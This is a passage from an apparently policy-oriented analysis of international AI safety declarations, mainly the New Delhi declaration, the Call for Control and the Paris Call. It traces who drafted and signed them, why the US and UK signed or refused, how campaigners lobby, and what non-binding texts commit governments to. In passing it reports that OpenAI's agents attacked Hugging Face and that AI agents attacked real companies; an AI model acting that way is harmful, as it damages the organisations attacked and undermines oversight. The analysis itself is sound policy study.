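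MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, noted that the declaration's wording fitted the Trump administration's positions. Kratsios wanted rules for particular uses and sectors rather than for AI as a whole. The endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty and created no international body with powers over anyone. Brookings, the American think tank, suggested that the US signature might show some openness to cooperation, provided it stays voluntary and non-binding.

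The section titles are one sign of an earlier change. When India announced the summit's seven themes in 2025, two of them were "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". By 10 February the corresponding sections of the declaration were called "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Neither "safe" nor "inclusion" would have pleased the US government. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had used his Paris speech to move the conversation from safety to opportunity, and Transformer had predicted at the time that the emphasis on inclusivity might put the Americans off.

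A text that fits a government's position is poor evidence that the government wrote it. American officials may have asked for the new titles, India may have chosen them in advance to avoid an argument, or another government may have preferred them. India also had its own reasons for a summit about growth and access, and it wanted many signatories. Only the drafts from before 10 February, or an official who worked on them, could settle the question.

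Amba Kak helps to run the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, she said the wide support for the declaration, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", showed that the industry approved of its agenda. This is a fair judgement of the content, but it doesn't show who chose the words, and she didn't claim that it did.

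### Texts that leaders can take or leave

Støre and Stubb avoided much of this problem with the Call for Control, which began over dinner and took about a week. Because there was no summit where every government had to agree, they could write a short text, phone the leaders most likely to support it, and publish it with whatever names they had. A government that disliked the text could stay off the list without stopping anyone else.

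The resulting text is about 240 words long, and its demands are stronger than any in the New Delhi declaration. The signatories want "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify what companies do. The US had rejected international oversight of AI at the UN a year earlier, and would almost certainly have blocked the second request if the text had needed its consent.

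Comparing the two lists of signatories shows how much the format matters. Of the 20 states behind the Call for Control, all but Bahrain, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 16 governments accepted a text with no mention of risk in February, then endorsed demands for testing and control in September. Some of the difference is due to the summer's incidents, which alarmed governments that had been calmer in February. Even so, the New Delhi text showed only what the 16 would accept together with about 70 others, not how far they would go in a smaller group.

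Even a text like this has some soft wording. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore" creating an institution and set no deadline. Støre and Stubb still had to satisfy 20 states as different as Estonia, Kazakhstan and South Africa. They were also flexible about who signed. The President of the Republic of Finland lists presidents and prime ministers, but also the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE, the last of whom is also a deputy prime minister.

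The format's weakness is that it gathers people who already agree. Neither the US nor China signed the Call for Control, and the companies whose models the leaders want to control had no part in it. This kind of text is a better choice for campaigners who need a clear public statement quickly, but it will do less for anyone who wants commitments from the governments with jurisdiction over the biggest developers.

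The Paris Call partly addresses that weakness by having companies sign beside states. The developers of frontier models accept duties in their own names, which makes it harder for them to say later that nobody asked them. But a company can also refuse to sign, which gives it the same bargaining power as a reluctant government at a summit. In September the leaders had called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, while in November the developers committed to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company's lawyers would want that kind of qualifier, although no published draft shows who asked for it.

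A campaigner's choice of format depends mostly on whose signature is still needed. Consensus is the only one of the three formats that has brought in both the United States and China, and it produced a strong warning in 2023 but almost nothing on safety in 2026. A joint text is the better choice when the companies have to change their conduct.

### How the Paris Call came about

Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, many by video. According to ABC Color, the French presidency said the meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. France had therefore been talking to the companies for almost five months, since before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

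Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the leaders of eight other countries joined Macron. The UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, sent representatives. Executives from seven companies, Bengio and other researchers, and people from civil society also took part. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* pointed out that the list of participants included no official representative of the EU. The absence is odd because the EU has the most extensive AI law of any jurisdiction represented there, and Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier.

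The signatories can't have written much of the declaration at the meeting, although they refer in it to what "today's discussions" had highlighted. It runs to nearly 900 words, divides duties among policy makers, developers and researchers, and had the support of ten companies by the evening. Only seven companies took part, so at least three signed a text presented as a summary of discussions they hadn't joined. France must have circulated a draft beforehand, though neither the Canadian nor the Dutch copy names the drafters.

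The drafters used much agreed language, citing the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, the company commitments made in Seoul, a UN Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control. The Call for Control, which two Nordic leaders had put together in a week, had thus become a precedent for the next declaration. This is a modest argument that a short text with few signatories can be worth the trouble.

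The official copies differ in wording. In the Élysée's version, the participants want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada published the same sentence without "verification". The Canadians seem to have posted their copy almost an hour before the Élysée did, so they may have used an older draft. If so, somebody added the word very late. But the Canadians updated their page that evening without adding the word, so it's also possible that somebody had removed it. Verification matters to campaigners because a promise that no outsider can check is easy to make. It would be worth asking the Canadian government which version it supports.

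The sources disagree more about who signed. The Canadian list has six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and Stanciuc also reported six states and ten companies. But Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It omits the Tokyo company Sakana AI and all four civil society organisations.

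The Dutch list is probably wrong about the states. It names exactly the nine countries whose leaders attended the meeting, counting France, so an official may have copied the attendance list by mistake. Late signatures are a less likely explanation, because the Dutch page gives 9 November as the date for all nine, and Stanciuc still counted six on the evening of the 10th.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British government confirmed the participation of its prime minister, Andy Burnham. He offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and promised to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. Neither is reported to have endorsed the text, whereas Stubb confirmed Finland's support.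 Libnanews is a small outlet, but its account matches the Canadian list, so six is the best figure for the launch. A British campaigner who wants to hold Burnham to the Paris Call would need confirmation from Downing Street before relying on the Dutch page.

### How advocacy groups reach the drafters

An official consultation is the most open way for outsiders to have a say. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, The Future Society, one of the non-profits that later organised the red lines campaign, ran a consultation with several French institutions. More than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations took part. The group's director, Nick Moës, afterwards told Transformer that a planned observatory on AI's energy use was an "important step forward" and matched recommendations from the consultation.

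A match is weak evidence of influence, though, because with so many participants making suggestions, a host can nearly always find some that agree with what it had already planned. The observatory also suited the host, which had put sustainability in the declaration's title. Moës wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks as well, but the drafters gave him almost nothing on that. A consultation would provide better evidence of influence if the host published the main requests next to the draft and explained which ones it had turned down.

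Leaks give advocacy groups a second chance to influence a text, but usually a late one. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, used the Transformer leak to attack the Paris draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the text its secretariat circulated to EU delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit. Its safety paragraph is identical to the leaked draft's, though the two texts differ in a sentence on governance and in a footnote that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Miotti and the other critics had only a few days, so their failure doesn't mean that public criticism never works. But together with the New Delhi drafts, it suggests that groups should expect the safety wording to be fixed at least a week before a summit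 opens.

That also limits side events, the meetings that organisations hold around a summit while ministers, officials and company staff are in the same city. An organiser who meets the right official at one is too late to change that summit's declaration but may influence the next. AI Safety Connect, which Nicolas Miailhe co-founded, has held such events on the risks of advanced AI since the Paris summit of February 2025. Groups that couldn't get into Bletchley had a similar programme of talks in London, the AI Fringe. Miailhe signed the Paris Call 21 months after his Paris event. His contacts may well have helped, but neither he nor the French government has to explain an invitation, and LawZero and Ifri also signed without being known for side events.

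Attending the meeting matters less than it seems to. Attendance was part of the dispute over the Bletchley summit in October 2023. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the open letter to Sunak, whose signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and objected to a closed event dominated by large technology companies. The government correctly answered that academics and civil society would be there. The guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both critical of the industry.

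But the answer dealt only with the guest list. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, after governments had agreed it, so a guest who first saw the text there couldn't change it. The letter came out two days before the summit, too late to affect the declaration even if Sunak had fully agreed with it. To have a say in the text, the critics would have needed to see a draft in the summer, when British officials were deciding what the summit would be about. Carnegie's account of its private advice to those officials suggests that some organisations had that kind of access and that unions did not.

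Co-signature goes further than a seat, since the organisation's name appears under the text. On the Canadian list, four organisations signed the Paris Call, each with a named person: LawZero with Yoshua Bengio, SaferAI with Henry Papadatos, AI Safety Connect with Miailhe, and Ifri with Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde. LawZero and SaferAI work on the risks of advanced models, so they had the expertise to propose technical wording if France asked for it, but it is unknown whether France did. The list does not show whether an organisation spent months helping to write the text or received it by email the night before.

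A group that has worked on a text can make its role much easier to prove if it keeps its dated comments and publishes them after the negotiations end, so that others can compare them with the final wording. Without such a record, it can be hard to establish from official sources even that a group signed. For example, a journalist who relied on the Dutch government's page would conclude that no advocacy group had signed the Paris Call.

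## How a government decides to sign, and how campaigners press it

When a host circulates a draft declaration, a few people in each government it approaches usually decide whether to sign. Parliaments seldom vote, because a declaration creates no legal obligation. The ministry responsible for technology judges the content. The foreign ministry considers relations with the host and allies, and asks its lawyers whether any phrase looks like a treaty commitment. If the leader will sign in person, or if signing could cause trouble with an important ally, the leader's office takes over. The full cabinet rarely discusses a declaration unless signing would change domestic policy.

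Ministers may have only a day to decide whether to sign. In a restricted briefing dated 23 June, *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade asked the foreign minister and the science and technology minister to agree that the country would endorse a "Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership". Both ministers had until the next day to approve it, and the prime minister was to receive the paper only for information. A group that had lobbied only the prime minister would have missed the two ministers who were deciding. This statement was about opportunity, however, and ministers might take longer over a safety text that the US disliked.

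Officials in most countries ask much the same questions before they recommend a signature.

| Question | Who usually answers it | What a campaigner can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Were we invited? | The foreign ministry, after asking the host | Evidence that the host accepts late signatures |
| Who else is signing? | Embassies abroad | Names of comparable countries that have confirmed |
| Does it bind us? | Government lawyers | A note on which promises the country already keeps |
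| Does it offend an ally? | The foreign ministry and the leader's office | Examples of other allies that signed without trouble |
| Does it fit domestic policy? | The technology ministry | The government's own manifesto, strategy and earlier signatures |

Governments seldom publish their reasons for signing or refusing. Outsiders have to infer them from what ministers said and, more reliably, from how the same government responded to similar texts.

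### New Zealand joins a year late

New Zealand was not among the 28 countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. ITP, New Zealand's association of IT professionals, said in *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* that the reason was unclear and suggested that the change of government might explain it. The dates fit, since New Zealanders had voted on 14 October and the new coalition didn't take office until 27 November, which left a caretaker government in charge during the summit. But the countries that signed were the ones that attended, and it is not publicly known whether Britain invited New Zealand.

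Lack of interest is a poor explanation. *Additional Item* (2023), a minute released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), records that the previous cabinet discussed AI on 24 July 2023, decided that its opportunities and risks deserved more work, and told MBIE to plan a programme with the foreign ministry and other agencies by early 2024.

The new government signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024. The cover sheet of MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that a cabinet committee took up a paper on the government's approach to AI five weeks later, on 26 June. The paper came from the technology minister, Judith Collins. Ministers had signed an international text on severe AI risks before the committee settled its general approach. This order would be odd for a treaty, but it is easy with a declaration that leaves each country free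 to choose its own rules. According to the NZ Herald, Collins's approach was "light-touch", with new regulation only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks.

On 23 October 2024 Collins announced that New Zealand would join the Bletchley Declaration too. By then every question in the table was easy to answer. New Zealand's closest allies had signed a year earlier, the text wasn't binding, and the government had already accepted a more detailed description of the dangers in Seoul. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Collins presented Bletchley, Seoul and the cabinet's support for the OECD's AI principles as parts of one position. She also promised to consult on a national strategy to encourage greater use of AI. Her statement doesn't explain why she acted in October. Britain may have asked, or officials may simply have been completing an outstanding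 task.

She didn't credit a campaign, and there is no documented link between a local group and the decision. That is only weak evidence that no group was involved, because the correspondence behind the decision is not public. Campaigners can easily request it under New Zealand's Official Information Act. In February 2025 somebody made a request under the Act about a joint statement on sanctions against the International Criminal Court. The request, reproduced in MFAT's *OIA 29939 International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2025), covered anything the signatories had sent New Zealand, including invitations to sign, and all communications between ministers and the ministry. MFAT replied within a month. A similar request about Bletchley would probably settle whether Britain asked New Zealand to sign and, if it also covered letters from outside organisations, whether a campaign had any part in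 the decision, although officials can withhold or redact documents.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued New Zealand's government declaration on joining Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* dates the accession to 23 October 2024, the day of the announcement. The British government didn't add New Zealand to its published list until 13 February 2025, so for almost four months the list wrongly suggested that New Zealand hadn't joined. More usefully for campaigners, the case shows that a government can join long after the launch, when the declaration is no longer in the news and signing demands almost nothing of it.

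### What changed for the United States between Paris and New Delhi

The US refused to sign in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. It signed in New Delhi a year later under the same president. Reporters and analysts gave several explanations for the refusal, and the New Delhi declaration helps to test them.

One was China. In Paris, Vance warned other countries against doing deals with "authoritarian regimes", and Jackson (2025) noted in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that the US was reluctant to cooperate with China, which did sign. But the US signed alongside China, Russia and Iran in New Delhi, so their signatures alone are evidently not enough to stop it from signing.

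The Times reported during the Paris summit that the US had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the UN or AI's effect on the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who was there, relays this in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The French came close to meeting the condition on existential risk, since their text barely mentioned danger at all, but the US still refused to sign. Campaigners who blame the safety wording for the refusal therefore have little evidence.

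The environment mattered more, though it may not have been an absolute bar to signing. France kept "sustainable" and "the planet" in the title of its declaration. MeriTalk reported that in New Delhi the US accepted a passage on AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". The drafters followed it with a call for energy-efficient systems, which turned a complaint about environmental damage into a shared engineering problem. That suited the Americans, whose own Energy Department had warned that the power grid would not cope with new data centres without action.

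"Inclusive" was the other word in the Paris title that the US was unlikely to accept. Trump had been attacking diversity and inclusion programmes, and Jackson was not surprised that Vance would not pledge to foster inclusive AI. This explanation is speculation, though Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as widespread. By the New Delhi summit, the drafters had replaced "inclusion" with "access" in the section titles and filled the text with voluntary measures.

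The politics had changed as well. In Paris, Vance wanted to announce a break with the previous administration, and refusing to sign helped him do that. He told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," before attacking countries that burden companies with rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios quoted that speech as the moment the conversation turned towards opportunity, so signing let the Americans claim that other governments had come to agree with them. The host had also changed from France, a member of the EU, whose regulation Vance disliked, to India, which wanted growth and as many signatures as possible.

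The wording, the host and the timing all changed at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. But the American position seems to have moved very little. At the UN in September 2026, Trump said the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, as Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The text had moved closer to the US position, and there is no documented campaign behind the American signature.

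Campaigners in Washington have mostly worked on Congress. Miotti (ControlAI) wrote that his group had given congressional offices in both parties a draft bill against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people and that nobody can control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also welcomed a similar bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Members of Congress can pass laws, hold hearings and embarrass officials. But the White House decides whether to sign a declaration, so a campaign that wins over 50 members of Congress may still be no closer to an American signature.

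### The United Kingdom's refusals

Downing Street said Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal well enough with "harder questions around national security", according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. A spokesman denied that the government was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US." Downing Street also told the BBC that it would only ever sign what was in the national interest, as Rediff's *US, UK refuse to sign international AI declaration* relayed, but that doesn't explain the refusal because it would fit any decision.

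Only one of the UK's two reasons for refusing to sign in Paris fits its decision to sign in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi text does not use the word "governance", so it had no unclear clause on governance for the UK to object to. But it covered national security no more fully than the Paris text, so if national security had decided the matter in Paris, the UK should have hesitated again.

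The US had also changed its answer by then. Britain and the US have made the same choice on all seven of the main declarations since 2023, signing four and staying out of the other three at launch. The match is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly every government present signed the first three, and the two countries have similar interests as homes to leading AI laboratories. The pattern would also fit British officials giving heavy weight to the question about offending an ally.

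The Call for Control was a harder case for the British government because it called for things that Britain had supported. Andy Burnham had been prime minister for about two months when it came out. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that he was about to meet Trump for the first time, at the UN, and wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more safeguards. "I would want to assure President Trump that we will take that approach," he said.

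Burnham set out his alternative in his speech to the General Assembly. Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". He argued that Britain was well placed as America's closest ally, with strong links to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil. He welcomed Norway's initiative and said the G20 plan would bring it together with other initiatives.

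The reasoning has some force. A government that has signed a demand for mandatory testing and a new international institution will find it harder to present itself to Trump as neutral. France also stayed off the list in September while it prepared its own declaration. Britain can offer technical help as well as goodwill. The American counterpart of its AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

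But other countries that try to bring rivals together did sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh had picked out Singapore as a possible bridge between China and the West because it had already been one on cybersecurity. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Call for Control and wrote that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. He evidently saw no conflict between signing and mediating. But Singapore doesn't depend on Washington in quite the way Britain does.

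Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former cabinet minister, thought ministers would not want to diverge from Washington partly because the AI Security Institute gets special access to American models, according to Nation.Cymru. Jones had left the government by then, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, signing could have put that access at risk, and Burnham had a practical reason to refuse even if he agreed with the whole text.

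Domestic policy may have been a further obstacle. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, while testing in Britain is voluntary. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A Labour author who wanted to ban superintelligence pointed out in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that more than a year had passed without a bill. There was still none when the Call for Control came out. A prime minister who signed it would have been asked why he demanded mandatory testing abroad but did not require it in Britain.

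### What campaigners can move in London

Jones asked for what Burnham had declined to do. On X he called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and urged the government to join them, then offer to broker an agreement with the US on how to apply the text. He suggested that the agreement might include mandatory testing of the most advanced models, designed so that no company or country lost its competitive advantage.

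A critic like Jones can influence a leader because he comes from the same party, has sat in cabinet and offers a way to change course without embarrassment. He also answered the honest-broker argument by proposing that Britain could both sign and mediate. But he had nothing to threaten Burnham with. A leader can ignore one former minister as long as other Labour MPs stay quiet, and the government did not take up his proposal at the UN.

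Ed Davey, who leads the opposition Liberal Democrats, called in his conference speech that week for a treaty to pause superintelligent AI and for an agency modelled on the IAEA. An opposition leader can get a subject into the news and make it awkward for the government to do nothing. But Davey asked for far more than the Call for Control does, so Burnham could reject his demand without having to explain why he wouldn't sign a one-page statement. Governments also dislike giving a rival party a victory.

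Parliamentary committees can get answers that campaigners can't. The House of Commons committee for business, innovation, science and trade invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. Its members wanted to know whether the companies would accept compulsory independent testing before release and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. These measures are close to the demands in the Call for Control. A company that publicly accepts them removes one of the government's excuses for not signing. But a committee can't sign anything itself, and ministers are free to reject its recommendations. Campaigners using this route need to get their questions to the members' staff before the hearing.

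### ControlAI's lists and its bill

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, has a page for taking action and a list of supporters. In Britain, ControlAI has focused on members of both Houses of Parliament, asking them to support its position publicly.

By December 2025 more than 100 of them had done so, led by the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. They urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict rules. The technology department replied that existing regulators already covered AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Two months later, during the New Delhi summit, the Labour peer Philip Hunt argued for a British-led moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and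 named ControlAI among those who had demanded a ban. Governments at the summit showed no interest in a moratorium.

ControlAI then drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for new legislation. The bill would ban people from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. It defines superintelligence as a system that could cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that might contribute to building such a system, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explained.

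Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The method is good at getting a response. A politician who is worried about AI but has no staff to write a bill can introduce one that is already drafted, and the government then has to state a position. Support from former ministers and a retired head of the civil service also makes it hard to dismiss the cause as eccentric. But bills from backbench MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get far after its second reading, scheduled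 for 13 November, without government support. The letter's seventy signatories are also only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. The earlier and broader demand for stricter rules had attracted more members, though ControlAI may have had less time to collect names for the letter.

The larger problem for anyone seeking a signature is that ControlAI was asking for something else. The letter was dated ten days before Stubb and Støre launched the Call for Control, so its signatories could not have mentioned that text. Miotti also rejected the milder approach on principle, writing that slowing development "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". A government that had just refused to ban superintelligence might have signed the Call for Control as a compromise, but no publicly documented ControlAI campaign asked it to.

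The timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted the G20 plan, which Burnham announced 11 days later. Britain was already due to hold the presidency, and any adviser looking for a venue would have thought of it. Burnham also promised principles and standards, while the letter's signatories wanted a prohibition. A shared phrase is weaker evidence still. The signatories called for "a coalition of the willing", and in December somebody familiar with the government's discussions used the same phrase to Politico, as Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relayed. But Britain had long been using that name for the group of countries supporting Ukraine.

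### PauseAI's marches

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to stop companies from developing frontier models and tries to build public pressure through protest. In February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. About 300 people attended at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, predicted that the march would look tiny compared with what came next.

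On 21 November PauseAI's British branch marched again, this time towards Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds". The figure is too vague for a proper comparison, but it doesn't suggest the growth Miller had hoped for, even after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies. The marchers had chosen a better target than in February, when they wanted company heads to support a pause publicly. This time they took their demands to the prime minister, who has the power to sign a declaration.

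Protest can show a leader that people outside the field are worried, and can bring together groups that usually argue with each other. Burnham told the UN "I know how worried people are", so he was paying some attention to public feeling. But several hundred marchers pose little threat to a British government, and they don't give officials wording to agree to. One marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems. The Call for Control doesn't call for a pause, so Burnham's signature on it would not have satisfied that marcher.

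Campaigners can also criticise a refusal afterwards. On the day the UK refused in Paris, the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The BBC and the Guardian covered the criticism, according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The government did not change its mind. Full Fact's main worry was misinformation, which had little to do with the reasons Downing Street gave. A statement like this would be more useful if it answered those reasons and asked the government to join late, as New Zealand did with Bletchley.

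### What the UK has done since September

The British government has kept working with the countries behind the Call for Control. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada on AI security, which covers common standards, technical work on testing and information sharing. The announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), mentions that Carney signed the Call for Control and that Burnham promised to put AI at the heart of the G20 presidency. On 9 November Burnham spoke with Macron about AI. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions the G20 and international standards but no signature, which is further reason to doubt the Dutch list that has Britain joining the Paris Call.

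Three days later, the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI agreed to strengthen cooperation between the AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart. They also agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's absence from Støre's list had evidently not damaged its relations with Norway.

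Burnham sounded much more alarmed by 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government listed four "guardrails" for the compact: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Ministers will probably discuss the next declaration there.

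Much of this overlaps with the Call for Control. The guardrails mainly differ in leaving out mandatory testing before release and a new international institution, the two requests that Trump's government was most likely to resent. This makes it more plausible that Britain stayed off the list in September because of its relations with Washington, not because of the text's general aims.

Burnham said his main reason for the warning was a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Two days earlier he had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the work and pensions ministry had just had to take services offline because of a cyberattack that he said AI tools had assisted. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace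 human control, calls for global action* reported that he found it "unbelievable" how fast the subject had grown in importance since July. He chose to quote his own government's scientists, though he could have heard much the same warning from ControlAI or the marchers. Campaigners can't write the institute's advice, but they can press the government to have it published, as Burnham did with this letter.

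Few people know what the compact will contain, Politico reported in December. The government expected to begin with private talks and make no substantive move when it took over the G20 presidency in Miami that month. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting. British groups that want mandatory testing in the compact will need to reach officials during those private talks, well before leaders arrive in Manchester.

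## What the text commits a signatory to

Officials who negotiate the Manchester Compact will argue over single words. A government that "commits" to testing AI models has promised more than one that "recognises the importance" of testing, even though nobody could take either government to court. The declarations since 2023 show how much the choice of verb matters, and how easily people who read only the press summary overestimate what a signatory has promised.

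### Why a declaration isn't a treaty

Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. A text's legal force depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves legally, so a government can't make it non-binding just by calling it a declaration. In 2017, the International Court of Justice ruled that a "memorandum of understanding" signed by Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. The judges took a clause on its entry into force as a sign that the two governments had meant it to bind them.

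The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up non-binding agreements in 2023 because states were using them more and facing more legal questions about them. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which are not law and may still change. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reports that the Commission defines a non-binding agreement as one made in writing between states or international organisations that, "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

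Fife (2026), the chair of the drafting committee, said in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that a written statement in the text that it isn't legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, had argued that such a statement should settle the matter without a qualifying adverb, but the committee qualified the rule because other clauses in the text might contradict the statement. If the participants left the question open, a reader has to weigh all the evidence together, including the circumstances in which they adopted the text and their conduct afterwards. The Commission plans to discuss a fuller list of indicators at its next session.

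None of the seven main AI declarations expressly states its own legal status. The governments in New Delhi used "voluntary and non-binding" only for the frameworks and principles they mentioned. But some members of the Commission warned against treating silence as evidence that a text is binding, and the other evidence suggests that none of the seven is. None has a clause on ratification, entry into force or dispute settlement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records the member states' approval of the Paris summit declaration as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

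Softly worded commitments can be legally binding, so the wording of these texts is not what makes them non-binding. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that duties merely to cooperate, negotiate or consult are legal obligations, and that a third party can judge, within limits, whether a state has carried them out in good faith. It distinguished them from commitments that states intend to be binding "solely at the political level". The governments at Bletchley resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation", which could have had legal force in a treaty.

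The Call for Control may not even count as a non-binding agreement, because Stubb, Støre and the other signatories made demands but promised each other nothing. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on such agreements, wants that work to cover documents that contain commitments, and Oyarzábal would exclude joint communiqués that consist of purely political declarations. The Paris Call contains many promises, but ten of its signatories are companies, and the Commission's definition covers only states and international organisations. If OpenAI's promises in Paris have any legal force, it comes from national law, such as the rules against misleading customers or investors.

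### What a non-binding text can still do

According to Santalova, Forteau warned in his first report that a text can have legal effects without being legally binding. This is why the Commission included the words "as such" in its definition. The agreement creates no obligations by itself, but other rules may give it some legal effect. Fife mentioned that states' non-binding agreements can help to show how they interpret an existing treaty, and that a country's own law may attach consequences to them. Signatories also keep the obligations they already had. When ministers in Seoul affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, they left those duties unchanged.

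A declaration's political effects usually matter more than its legal ones. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised to respect human rights, without making the promise legally binding. The next year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record Soviet violations. The authorities imprisoned many of its members, but the promise let critics at home and abroad judge the Soviet government by a standard it had accepted. The Final Act had two advantages over most AI declarations. Its signatories made specific promises about their own conduct, and they agreed to meet again in Belgrade to review what they had done.

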